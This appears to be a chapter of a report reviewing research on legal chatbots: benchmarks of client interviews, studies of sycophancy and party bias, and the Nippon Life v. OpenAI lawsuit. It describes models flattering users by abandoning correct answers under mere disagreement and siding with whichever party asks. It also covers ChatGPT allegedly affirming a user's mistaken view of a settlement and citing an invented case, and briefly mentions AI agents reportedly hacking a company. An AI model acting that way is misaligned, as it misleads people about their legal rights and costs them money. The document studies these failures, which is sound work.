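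In one simulated consultation, Kimi K2.6 advised a withdrawn client who alleged that an online post reporting suspected child abuse had violated a child's privacy and reputation. The client dodged questions about whether the photo in the post was masked, and the model did not press for other essential facts, such as whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Without these facts, its memo assumed in the client's favour that the child was identifiable and the report was fabricated, then planned claims for deletion, an apology and damages.

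Both models ended the interview after eight of their ten turns, so they could have asked more. Asking too little seems to be a long-standing weakness. On *LeCoDe* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026), an older benchmark built from real consultations that Chinese lawyers had livestreamed, GPT-4 achieved only 35.9% recall on the points that needed clarifying.

On DLawBench, models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. They had much less trouble with adversarial clients, probably because people who argue also reveal a lot. The researchers call it a paradox that models were weakest with the clients who most needed guidance. Human lawyers presumably also learn less from people who won't talk. DLawBench gives no scores for lawyers interviewing the same clients, so it is unclear how much of the drop a good lawyer could avoid.

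### How much of this is sycophancy?

DLawBench treats high coverage combined with low resolution as a sign of sycophancy, because the memo accepts the client's story without correcting it. But a model that doesn't know the law on bonuses would produce the same pattern without being sycophantic. Distinguishing the two requires changing which side is asking, as in the deposit example, and DLawBench never does this, although it does vary the client's manner.

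The choice of clients adds to the problem because every client is wrong about something, so accepting their account is usually an error. A model that doubted everyone would gain marks on the disputed facts and lose them on the facts the client had right, but those are only about a third of the total. As with MyCity's answers to business owners, the questions mostly allow errors in one direction. Adding clients who underestimate their rights would help, because a sycophantic model would let them give up good claims.

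The paper's list of types of sycophancy is also very broad. Some types fit the name well, such as asking for documents that would prove the client's theory instead of checking whether it is true. Others, such as confusing two legal concepts or putting events in the wrong order, could favour either side.

Human checks support parts of the scoring. Legal experts reviewed 422 of the panel's decisions on whether a model had asked a listed question or addressed a listed point, and the panel matched the majority of experts on 95.5% of them. Other reviewers correctly identified a simulated client's intended style 96.9% of the time. However, the experts didn't review the panel's decisions on whether a memo had resolved a fact, which the sycophancy finding depends on.

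The court's version can also be an unfair standard for judging a client's beliefs. One US case involves a mother whose husband took their three daughters in violation of a restraining order. She believed that the police had to enforce the order because a Colorado statute said officers "shall" arrest violators. The Supreme Court held that the statute left the police discretion and gave her no protected right to enforcement, and the reference answers follow that ruling. But a federal appeals court had decided in her favour on the claim against the town. A model that supports her is wrong, because the Supreme Court's decision is binding, but experienced judges made the same mistake. The case record keeps the original dates and statute numbers, so models may recognise the case from their training data.

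### False premises

DLawBench's clients make mistaken claims over a whole interview, but a single question can also contain one. For example, "How do I claim the double deposit my landlord owes me?" assumes that the landlord owes it. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that four models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, often answered as though such false legal premises were true. The models were also bad at recalling the law, giving false answers to between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of direct questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases.

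Those models are long out of date, and the questions concerned court decisions, not statutes. Newer tools have still accepted some false premises, as ChatGPT did in the Which? test when a question misstated the ISA allowance as £25,000.

Few legal benchmarks would reveal the problem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and a co-author, 2026) argues that most use questions that experts have already tidied up, so they measure a model's best performance. People without lawyers bury the key fact, leave others out and rely on folk beliefs about the law. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tested part of this by rewriting LegalBench scenarios in the language of laypeople and of people in distress. Of three leading models, at least one was almost unaffected and at least one got steadily worse as the language became less expert. Distressed wording sometimes helped because it emphasised the key fact.

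### When the user disagrees

Real users can tell a chatbot that its answer is wrong, but DLawBench's adversarial clients can't object to the memo because they never see it. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* (2026) tested how well models keep to correct answers when a user objects without giving a legal reason. Its 180 questions, mostly on US law, included items from LegalBench and new ones in the style of the bar exam.

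In 6,305 exchanges, models abandoned an initially correct answer 62.1% of the time. On questions with four options, they adopted the wrong answer the user suggested 49.6% of the time. Random variation would explain some of these changes but probably not most, because newer models usually give the same answer when asked again, even on disputes that divided judges.

One model kept its correct answer on fewer than 7% of the questions when objections came one after another, although it ranked second safest on a measure that gives extra weight to pressure from people claiming legal authority. It abandoned most of its correct answers after ordinary disagreement, before any user claimed to be a lawyer. The model that best resisted claims of legal authority still changed its answer on 70.7% of questions when the user simply disagreed.

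A model's overall accuracy did not indicate how sycophantic it was. All the models got between 60.0% and 68.9% of the questions right at first, but their scores on the study's sycophancy index ranged from 0.17 to 0.78.

Research outside law also finds that a plain assertion can sway a model more than an appeal to authority. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. When the user asserted a wrong answer without support, the models gave in 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% when the user cited an authority. *SPINE* (2026), which measures sycophancy over long conversations, offers a possible explanation. Developers train models to refuse when a user presses them to endorse a stereotype, but do not give them equivalent training to defend a correct fact against someone who keeps objecting.

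A model can also err by keeping its old answer despite new information that should change it, which *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls stubbornness. The paper tests the same question under several conditions, including unsupported pressure, new information, and both. Pressure alone doesn't change the correct answer, but a model should switch when the new information conflicts with the original answer. *Resistant to Lawyers* measures how often models give up correct answers, so a low score doesn't show whether a model would correct its mistakes when a user points them out.

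### Misleading legal texts

Users may also put pressure on a model unintentionally, by pasting in a document that misstates the law. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions for *Sycophants in the Courtroom* about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered the questions with no accompanying text, with the real laws, and with versions in which a language model had altered details such as dates, scope or the relationship between provisions. The instructions allowed the models to disregard a text that seemed misleading. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, on these questions and on medical ones.

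| Model | Law, no text | Law, real text | Law, altered text | Medicine, no text | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 18.9 |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 18.8 |

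Random guessing would score 25%, so most of the models did worse than chance when given an altered law. GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6% of the questions correctly from memory and 13.4% with the altered texts, so the false text turned a correct answer into a wrong one on at least 49% of the questions.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more easily misled and that the problem is worst in law. The evidence for both claims is weak. The two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same with altered laws, although one is six times the size of the other, and among the Qwen models the larger one did slightly better. The apparent effect of size comes mostly from comparing different families of models. Four of the seven models scored lower with altered medical texts than with altered laws, and only the GPT-OSS models did much better with the medical texts.

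If someone supplies what looks like the official text of a law, a model should usually prefer it to its own memory, which may be out of date. Relying on an altered text in this way is not quite sycophancy, because no user has expressed a wish. A model that reads the altered law more accurately will also reach the wrong answer more reliably. This may be why the results differ from those on spoken disagreement, which larger models and those trained to reason tend to resist better, according to the research summarised in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026).

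Users may paste in an old version of a statute from an outdated website, with the wrong dates and scope, or a misquotation from an opponent's letter, though few will paste in a deliberately falsified statute. The results suggest that a chatbot can't be relied on to notice such errors.

### The same dispute from both sides

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) changed only which party was the user in 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, loans, inheritances and child custody. For each dispute, they prepared two accounts of the same facts, one from each party's point of view. Every prompt contained both accounts and asked whether the model would side with "You" or "Them". They swapped the labels "my side" and "their side" and the order of the accounts, for a total of 240 prompts.

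The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the probability each model assigned to the two possible answers. Both strongly favoured whichever party was the user. For GPT-4.1, labelling a position as the user's raised the log-odds of the model siding with it by an average of 9.34, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000 (e^9.34). A shift this large would not necessarily change the answer, because a model that was almost certain of one side could still pick it afterwards. In a minority of the disputes, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user.

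Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to imagine not knowing, reduced its bias towards the user but did not remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party instead. Qwen stayed strongly biased towards the user whatever the instruction.

Hiding the information worked better. The researchers put the dispute to a fresh copy of the model, with the parties labelled by random letters such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and gave the copy's verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 79% of the time, and its bias shrank sharply. But it followed 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and only 76% of those that didn't. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The seven-point gap does show that some bias remained, but it is weak evidence that the sycophancy was knowing.

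In these disputes, the models rarely consulted a copy unprompted, and when they did, they often left out necessary information. Users can do it themselves by starting a new conversation with memory of earlier chats switched off and describing the dispute as one between two other people. In *Cross-Examining Your AI*, a column in the Oklahoma Bar Journal, Bays (2026) similarly recommends that lawyers write neutral prompts to get the truth instead of affirmation. The experiment suggests that leaving out who is asking works better than asking the model to disregard it.

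The method has limits in legal disputes. Whether someone is the landlord or the tenant usually matters to the answer, so the user should keep the parties' roles and hide only which party is the user. Hiding the user's identity can't correct a slanted account, and a tenant who writes both sides will probably write the landlord's less persuasively. Finally, the two models in the study were asked which side they would take, not what a statute required, and newer models may behave differently.

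### Advice and advocacy

Taking a client's side is part of a lawyer's job, so a chatbot that does it is not always at fault. If a tenant asks for a letter to the landlord, the letter should argue the tenant's case, but if the tenant asks who would win in court, the chatbot should give the same answer it would give the landlord.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, an essay about the lawsuit over a user who tried to reopen a settled claim with ChatGPT's help, makes a similar distinction: the relevant facts and the user's objectives should affect the answer, but the legal conclusion the user hopes for should not. Agreement alone does not show that a chatbot is deferring to the user, because the user may be right. The essay proposes a paired test in which one user hints that a letter is wrong and another gives no hint. The tester would compare the chatbot's conclusions, its confidence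 and its treatment of unfavourable law. A chatbot that disagrees by default would also fail the test.

A chatbot can assess a dispute impartially and still give each side different advice. A tenant and a landlord want different things, so it can look harder for the tenant's defences when the tenant asks, and recommend different next steps to each. In Huang's case, for example, a good memo would have rejected Huang's theory and then offered a better one, which is more useful to a client than either agreement or neutrality.

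A letter to an opponent doesn't normally list the weaknesses of the sender's case, but a memo to a client should, because the client needs to know them to decide whether to sue. Claude Opus 4.6's memo on the bonus largely left them out. Advocacy doesn't justify misstating the law in either document. A demand for double the deposit is bad advocacy if the landlord paid within a deadline plainly set by the statute, because the landlord can look it up.

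Users often ask for advocacy without realising that they also need an assessment. A user who asks for a letter demanding "the double deposit I'm owed" wants advocacy, but the letter depends on an assessment that nobody has made. A lawyer who asks for the best argument for a weak claim has probably already judged it to be weak, while a tenant may not know that it is. On the related question of whether a model should be sceptical of its prompt, Dahl and colleagues suggest that for people without lawyers, avoiding false statements of law may matter more than staying faithful to the prompt, while the reverse may hold for sophisticated lawyers.

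A chatbot asked to write a letter demanding money from a landlord often can't tell whether the user is a lawyer or a tenant. If it writes the letter but first points out that the landlord seems to have paid on time, a lawyer loses a few seconds, whereas a tenant who gets no warning may pay a court fee to pursue money that the landlord doesn't owe.

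## Leaning towards governments, companies or one parent

A chatbot that gives a landlord and a tenant the same answer may still favour landlords. To detect this bias, a tester needs to know what a neutral answer would be, which is hard to establish when the law only requires something "reasonable". Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, used ordinary people's answers as the standard and found that models tended to be more generous to governments and companies than people were.

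### Twenty-five reasonable quantities

The researchers, all at Duke University, put 25 questions to 500 people and to 26 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each question asked for a number, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering to make repairs, or the days the government can detain an immigrant to remove them. Thirteen came from a 2018 survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia. About half the people gave the number they thought legally reasonable, and the other half gave the number they thought ideal. The researchers compared the models with the first group.

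Each model answered every question 20 times at a temperature of 1, with instructions to give only a number and no reasoning. That produced up to 520 model answers per question before the researchers removed unusable replies and extreme values. The questions did not name a state or country.

Three statistical tests compared the two sets of answers. The first (Brown–Forsythe) asks whether one group's answers are more spread out, and the second (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) whether the two distributions differ in any way. The third (Brunner–Munzel) asks which group tends to give higher numbers. It estimates

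p = P(M > H) + ½P(M = H)

where M is a randomly chosen model answer and H a randomly chosen human one. If p is 0.5, neither group tends to answer higher. The researchers also corrected for the fact that 25 questions give chance 25 opportunities to produce a difference.

Models' answers were broadly similar to people's. The two groups differed significantly in direction on nineteen questions, but p was above 0.8 or below 0.2 on only four of them. The models also tended to agree with each other more than people did. On the landlord's notice, for example, nearly all of them answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. There were exceptions, such as immigrant detention, where the typical distance from the median was 60 days for models and 8 for people.

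### Who gains from the difference

The table shows nine of the questions. The fourth column gives p as a percentage, so ties count as half.

| Quantity | People's median | Models' median | Model's answer higher | Models' answers favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant for removal | 10 | 90 | 94% | Government |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 | 79% | Government |
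| Minutes for a police traffic stop | 12 | 15 | 66% | Government |
| Price of a city permit for a demonstration | not given | $50 | 32% | Demonstrators |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 | 78% | Employers |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 17% | Carmakers |
| Unexpected extra costs in a $10,000 building contract | not given | not given | 22% | Customers |
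| Data breaches at a technology company per year | not given | 0 | 36% | Customers |
| Weeks of delay in a construction project | not given | not given | 52% | Neither |

The results on the permit, the building costs and the data breaches go against the supposed lean, and Patel and colleagues do not weigh them against the other results. Six questions showed no significant lean in either direction, including those on construction delays, how long someone may take to accept a business contract, and how many loud events a football field may hold near a quiet neighbourhood.

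One result that the researchers count as favouring companies could mean the opposite. They asked for the reasonable likelihood that a company found liable for pollution will pollute again, and the median answer was 50% for people and 30% for models. The models' lower figure is more favourable to companies if it is a prediction, but stricter if it describes how much repeat pollution is acceptable.

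Five of the 25 questions set a government against an individual. Four of them leaned towards the government, including the fifth, on tracking a suspect's car by GPS without a warrant. If each question were equally likely to lean either way, there would be a three in eight chance of at least four leaning in the same direction. Four out of five is therefore weak evidence of a general lean, although the gap on detention is very large.

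### When the models' number is in a statute

Another possible explanation for that gap is that the models were recalling actual laws. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and requires it to detain them during that period. The models' median was exactly 90 days. Similarly, California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice for a landlord's entry, and Massachusetts limits most non-compete clauses to 12 months. If the models were recalling laws like these, the difference on detention mostly reflects how few people know the immigration statute.

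Patel and colleagues think models' training data is unlikely to contain answers to questions about reasonableness. It almost certainly contains answers for these three quantities, though nobody has tested whether the models used those answers.

A chatbot that recalls a statute can still answer wrongly, because the number it gives may come from another place's law. California makes nearly all non-compete clauses void, so an employee there who is told that 12 months is reasonable might turn down a job they are free to take. People's answers can be wrong too. The US Supreme Court held in 2012 that attaching a GPS tracker to a car is a search, for which police normally need a warrant. Neither the people's median of 1 nor the models' median of 2 fits that ruling well, whether the unit is weeks, as in the question, or days, as in the paper's account of the results.

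The study therefore measures agreement with lay people, which matters for a jury's decision about reasonable care but is little evidence of whether a chatbot states a statute correctly. The study also did not let the models ask where the user lived or explain that the answer depends on location.

Patel and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say they did not design the questions to detect a lean towards governments or companies. They also did not ask about the participants' politics. If the participants distrusted the government more than most people do, a neutral model would look pro-government compared with them. The tests also make the results look firmer than they are, because they treat 20 answers from one model as independent opinions.

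The study also reports that models answered more like men, white people, people over 44 and graduates than like people outside each of those groups. These differences are tiny. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the models' average similarity was 0.702 to men and 0.695 to women. The differences were statistically significant, but the researchers had simulated thousands of comparisons, and with enough comparisons almost any difference becomes significant.

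### One divorce, with and without names

A more direct test for party bias changes only who the parties are. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a divorce under Czech law, which requires courts to decide according to the child's best interests, whatever the parents' gender. Experts wrote one scenario covering the couple's home, income, debts and children. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2.

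The researchers then gave one parent one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent, and asked four models how the parents should divide the children's time. They ran each combination 20 times. The table shows the average percentage of time the models gave the parent with the problem. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much the names widened the gap between the second parent and the first.

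| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Added by the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 15 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 0 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but with Llama the gap was just as large when the parents were called Parent1 and Parent2. In both versions, the second parent took the parental leave and earns less. A model might give that parent more time for having done more of the childcare, or might infer from the leave that Parent2 is the mother. Harašta and colleagues acknowledge these problems and note that always listing Adam first may have affected the results. A version in which Adam took the leave would help separate these explanations.

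When a parent had repeatedly physically harmed the children, Claude gave that parent 8% of the time if he was called Adam, 67% if she was called Eve and 3% if the name was Parent2. A woman's name alone seems unlikely to have such a large effect. Claude or the program recording its answers may sometimes have mixed up the two parents' shares. For instance, when Eve was violent towards Adam, her recorded share was 68%, and the remaining 32% is close to the 30% that Parent2 received for the same conduct. This is hard to check because the final dataset mostly omits the models' full answers.

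Three of the nine problems (harm to the children, violence towards the other parent and controlling the children's contacts) account for most of Claude's gap. Without them, the names add about two points instead of 15. Some results also went against the mother, such as the one for intravenous drug use, where Claude gave Adam 19% and Eve 5%.

A more believable difference appeared when one parent moved the children to Prague, three hours away, without the other's consent. Gemini gave the parent who moved 33% of the parenting time when that parent was named Adam and 74% when named Eve. With the labels Parent1 and Parent2 instead, the figures were 42% and 65%. A father who received this answer might give up a reasonable claim to more time.

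If the lean towards mothers is real, it could still be an accurate prediction of what courts do. Czech courts awarded sole custody to the mother in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. But a father who asks what the law provides should not get a worse answer because other fathers have lost custody cases. Harašta and colleagues ran no significance tests and present their results as exploratory. They also used one scenario and mostly small, cheap models, so the study does not show how the leading chatbots would treat divorcing parents in general.

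### Traits that should not affect a sentence

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, but of criminal cases. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender, the victim's savings or the judge's religion, to produce 177,100 versions. They left out cases where a detail could matter legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They then had models act as the judge and set a sentence.

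With the temperature at 0, changing one detail altered the sentence in 7.5% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. To separate bias from random variation, the researchers tested whether each of 96 details consistently raised or lowered sentences. About ten details would pass their looser test by chance. Between 12 and 39 passed for each of the 15 models, and for 14 models the number was too high to be explained by chance.

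Most of the effects were small, and their direction varied between models. Gemini Flash 1.5 gave women sentences about 11% longer than men's, while Qwen2.5 72B gave women sentences about 4% shorter. Hu and colleagues write that models which responded to gender generally treated women more leniently, in line with research on human courts. However, their detailed results include at least four models that treated women more harshly.

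Savings had a more consistent effect. Several models gave sentences up to 11% shorter to a defendant with no savings than to one with a million yuan. This pattern did not consistently favour the poor, because some of the same models also gave shorter sentences when the victim had no savings. Sentences were longer when the judge had no savings.

These results show that irrelevant facts can influence a model, but they do not show a preference for one side. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and all are now old. They were also inaccurate, missing the real sentence by more than five years on average. The more accurate models showed more bias, possibly because they had learned the habits of real courts along with the law.

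Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that models trained on court judgments favour the prosecution, because judgments usually describe the facts from the prosecution's point of view. One such model, trained specifically to predict verdicts, returned guilty verdicts for 83% of defendants whom South Korean courts had acquitted. Hu and colleagues did not test for this bias.

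The evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. In another of Jeong and Lee's tests, a small model with a plain prompt convicted 30% of the innocent defendants and 30% of the guilty ones, so it could not tell them apart and leaned towards acquittal. When the prompt made it break down the facts and reason in three steps, it convicted 53% of the innocent and 96% of the guilty. Adding a copy of the model that argued for the defence cut those figures to 11% and 66%. The model's lean changed too much with the prompt to be a fixed preference for the state.

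### A model judge unmoved by sympathy

In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, which is some evidence against bias based on who a party is. The four versions of the experiment combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court decision that followed or departed from precedent. Law students and 31 US federal judges had taken part in the same experiment, and GPT-4o's decisions resembled the students' rather than the judges'.

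Posner and Saran (2025) also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like those judges, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited. They told it to consider sympathy and asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner's later work on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute found the same strict rule-following.

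This is good evidence that a likeable party does not automatically get a favourable decision from a model. It is still compatible with the small effects in the Chinese cases, because a trait that shortens a sentence by 5% would rarely change the outcome of an appeal. The experiment also did not test for bias towards one side, and a model could ignore how likeable a defendant is and still consistently favour prosecutors.

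### Whether a general party bias exists

Nobody has shown that chatbots generally favour governments, companies or any other class of party on statutory questions. The evidence for a lean towards governments comes from a handful of questions, and the immigration statute probably explains the most striking of them. The evidence for a lean towards mothers comes from one scenario, varies between models and may partly reflect a recording error. MyCity's errors in favour of business owners are no better evidence, because almost all the published questions allowed errors in only that direction. There is much stronger evidence that chatbots side with the user, because researchers have isolated this effect by changing only which party is asking.

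A smaller party bias could still exist, because none of these studies was designed to find one in answers about statutes. A balanced test like the one in the deposit example could detect it, but only if the test were large. If 60% of a chatbot's wrong answers favoured landlords, a tester would need about 200 wrong answers to distinguish that reliably from an even split. A chatbot that was 90% accurate would give that many in about 2,000 questions.

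## Nippon Life v. OpenAI: a settled claim reopened with ChatGPT

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is suing OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over help that ChatGPT gave a user. She had settled a disability claim against the insurer and then used ChatGPT to try to reopen it. Most of what is publicly known about the conversation comes from the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed on 4 March 2026, and no court has yet tested its allegations.

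### The settlement and the lawyer's letter

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, whose staff had long-term disability cover from Nippon Life. In 2019 she claimed for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid until November 2021, when it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued a year later, and they settled on 2 January 2024. In return for a payment, Dela Torre released the insurer from all claims connected with the policy, known or unknown, and agreed to have her case dismissed with prejudice. The court dismissed it on 24 January.

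On 3 January 2025 she wrote to her lawyer that errors and missing documents had affected the settlement, and that she wanted to challenge it. The lawyer replied four days later that there had been no such errors, that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted (manipulated into doubting her own judgment). The answer was allegedly yes, on the grounds that the letter invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility. She dismissed her lawyers and on 22 January filed a motion, allegedly drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case.

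She asked about how the lawyer had treated her, and according to the insurer, ChatGPT's answer was about that too. But the letter's main point was legal, and a lawyer can be right about what a release does even while being dismissive.

### What Rule 60(b) allows

A release is a promise in a contract to give up claims. A dismissal with prejudice is a court order that ends a case and bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claim again. Dela Torre had to overcome both, because even if the court had undone the dismissal, the insurer could still have relied on the release.

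The motion invoked Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a federal court lift a final judgment or order for a limited set of reasons, including mistake, new evidence, fraud or misconduct by the opposing party, and a void judgment. The rule also allows relief for any other reason that justifies it, but courts reserve this ground for extraordinary circumstances. A motion based on mistake, new evidence, fraud or misconduct must come within a year of the order.

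If ChatGPT drafted the motion, it found the right rule, and Dela Torre filed two days before the one-year deadline. Her lawyer's statement that the case could not be reopened was slightly too absolute. The motion erred in applying the rule's conditions to the facts.

According to Nippon Life, the motion made two arguments. The first was that Dela Torre's own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The motion relied on paragraph (3) for this, but that paragraph covers misconduct by an *opposing* party. The second was that she received the agreement late and only then discovered some of its terms, which the motion treated as new evidence under paragraph (2). That paragraph requires evidence that she could not have found with reasonable diligence in time to seek a new trial, normally within 28 days of the judgment. This argument is less clearly wrong, because it depends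 on when she asked for a copy and when she got one, but people can usually get a copy of a contract they have signed by asking for it.

The court denied the motion on 13 February 2025. It found that Dela Torre had changed her mind about the agreement, and wrote that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". According to the insurer, the court also held that the settlement was valid and enforceable, and Dela Torre later conceded this.

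### What a correct answer would have said

Dela Torre had given up her claims, and regret is not a ground for reopening a case, so her lawyer was right in substance. A correct answer to the uploaded letter would have included that point, the exceptions in Rule 60(b), and a question about whether any of them might apply, in particular whether the insurer had misled her. It would also have included a warning that the one-year limit was 17 days away.

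Her complaint about the lawyers needed a separate answer. If they had pressed her to sign a blank page, she might have had a malpractice claim, for which Illinois generally allows two years to sue. A chatbot that only told her to trust the letter would have missed that possible claim. One letter is not enough to tell whether she was being gaslighted, and the honest reply was that the letter's tone had no bearing on whether the case could be reopened.

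This answer might not have stopped her. She already wanted to challenge the settlement, and a correct letter from her own lawyer had not changed her mind.

### Dozens of papers and an invented case

After the motion to reopen, Dela Torre filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the closed case. She also sued two other companies and added Nippon Life to that lawsuit in March 2025. Nippon Life lists another 57 papers from that lawsuit, not counting one that appears on two of its lists, and alleges that ChatGPT helped write all of them. One asked the court to make the insurer's lawyer prove that he had been injured in an accident, though the court had already given him extra time because of the accident.

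Another cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 decision of a federal court in South Carolina. The insurer found no such decision at that citation, but ChatGPT summarised the case when the insurer asked about it. A 2011 Illinois Supreme Court decision of the same name does concern an arbitration clause, so ChatGPT may have garbled a real case.

Invented citations have been the best-known failure of chatbots in court since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which lawyers relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. They are easier to catch than a wrong conclusion about a real rule. Rule 60(b)(3) exists, so a reader who looks it up will catch the error only by noticing the words "opposing party".

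### The claims against OpenAI

Nippon Life claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract by inducing Dela Torre to break it, that it aided her abuse of the court process, and that it practised law without a licence. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation, roughly what it says the filings cost it, and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

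US states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, which means giving legal advice or preparing court papers for another person without a licence. The complaint cites the Illinois Attorney Act, which requires a licence from the state's Supreme Court. That court has defined the practice of law to include drafting court papers and advising clients on any legal matter. People may represent themselves, but Kalish (2026) notes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that this exemption does not cover an unlicensed friend who does the work for them. Kalish thinks a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services would fit OpenAI better, but the insurer did not invoke it.

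In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

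The argument that ChatGPT is not a person has limited force because the defendant is OpenAI, which is a legal person. The insurer made this point in its response and compared OpenAI to a manufacturer responsible for its product. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice while describing it as a mere predictor of words. These positions are compatible up to a point, since a legal textbook is useful despite having no knowledge of its own. Unlike a textbook, though, ChatGPT can draft a motion about one user's settlement, and drafting court papers for a particular person is close to the centre of the Illinois definition of the practice of law.

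The contract interference claim looks weaker. The insurer has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. It argues that OpenAI knew because she described the settlement to ChatGPT and the company monitors conversations, but it does not allege that any employee read this one. The timeline in the complaint also counts against inducement. Four days before she allegedly turned to ChatGPT, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and the complaint says the chatbot "encouraged and reinforced" that desire.

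On intent, the insurer cites legal scholars who argue that AI agents can show behaviour the law associates with intent, such as persistence. It later filed a motion about an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, because OpenAI had described them as "hyperfocused" on their goal. In reply to the scholars' argument, OpenAI said that what matters is whether the AI desired the outcome. On either view, the agents' behaviour in the hacking incident is little evidence of what happened when a chatbot read a lawyer's letter.

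The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion had been reported by early December. At this stage the court assumes the insurer's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A ruling for either side would therefore not establish what ChatGPT told Dela Torre.

### One conversation, told by an opponent

The complaint paraphrases ChatGPT's answer about the letter without quoting it or citing a document, so outsiders can't check how Dela Torre put the question, what else she told ChatGPT, or whether it warned her that the lawyer might be right. There is better evidence that she used ChatGPT at all. In a court filing she called it a tool for people without lawyers, and some of her papers contain the same scales-of-justice symbol as ChatGPT's answers.

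It would take a paired test, not just a full transcript, to show that ChatGPT sided with her because she was the user. The model is also out of date, since the conversation took place in January 2025.

The bigger problem is that the case doesn't show how often this happens. Someone who accepts a lawyer's advice because of ChatGPT's answers has no reason to appear in a court file, and an insurer has no reason to sue over a user who found a valid claim. The order the insurer wants would affect those people too if it stopped ChatGPT from answering legal questions in Illinois. Judging that sensibly would require estimating how many people ChatGPT helps and how many it misleads.

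### How many complaints AI writes

Kalish cites two studies as finding that over 18% of recent filings by self-represented litigants (people without a lawyer) contained writing flagged as AI-generated. Only one of the studies reports a figure that high, and that figure may also include filings by people with lawyers.

In that study, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), Shah and Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen federal civil complaints through a commercial detector from Pangram Labs. The sample included 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The detector flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

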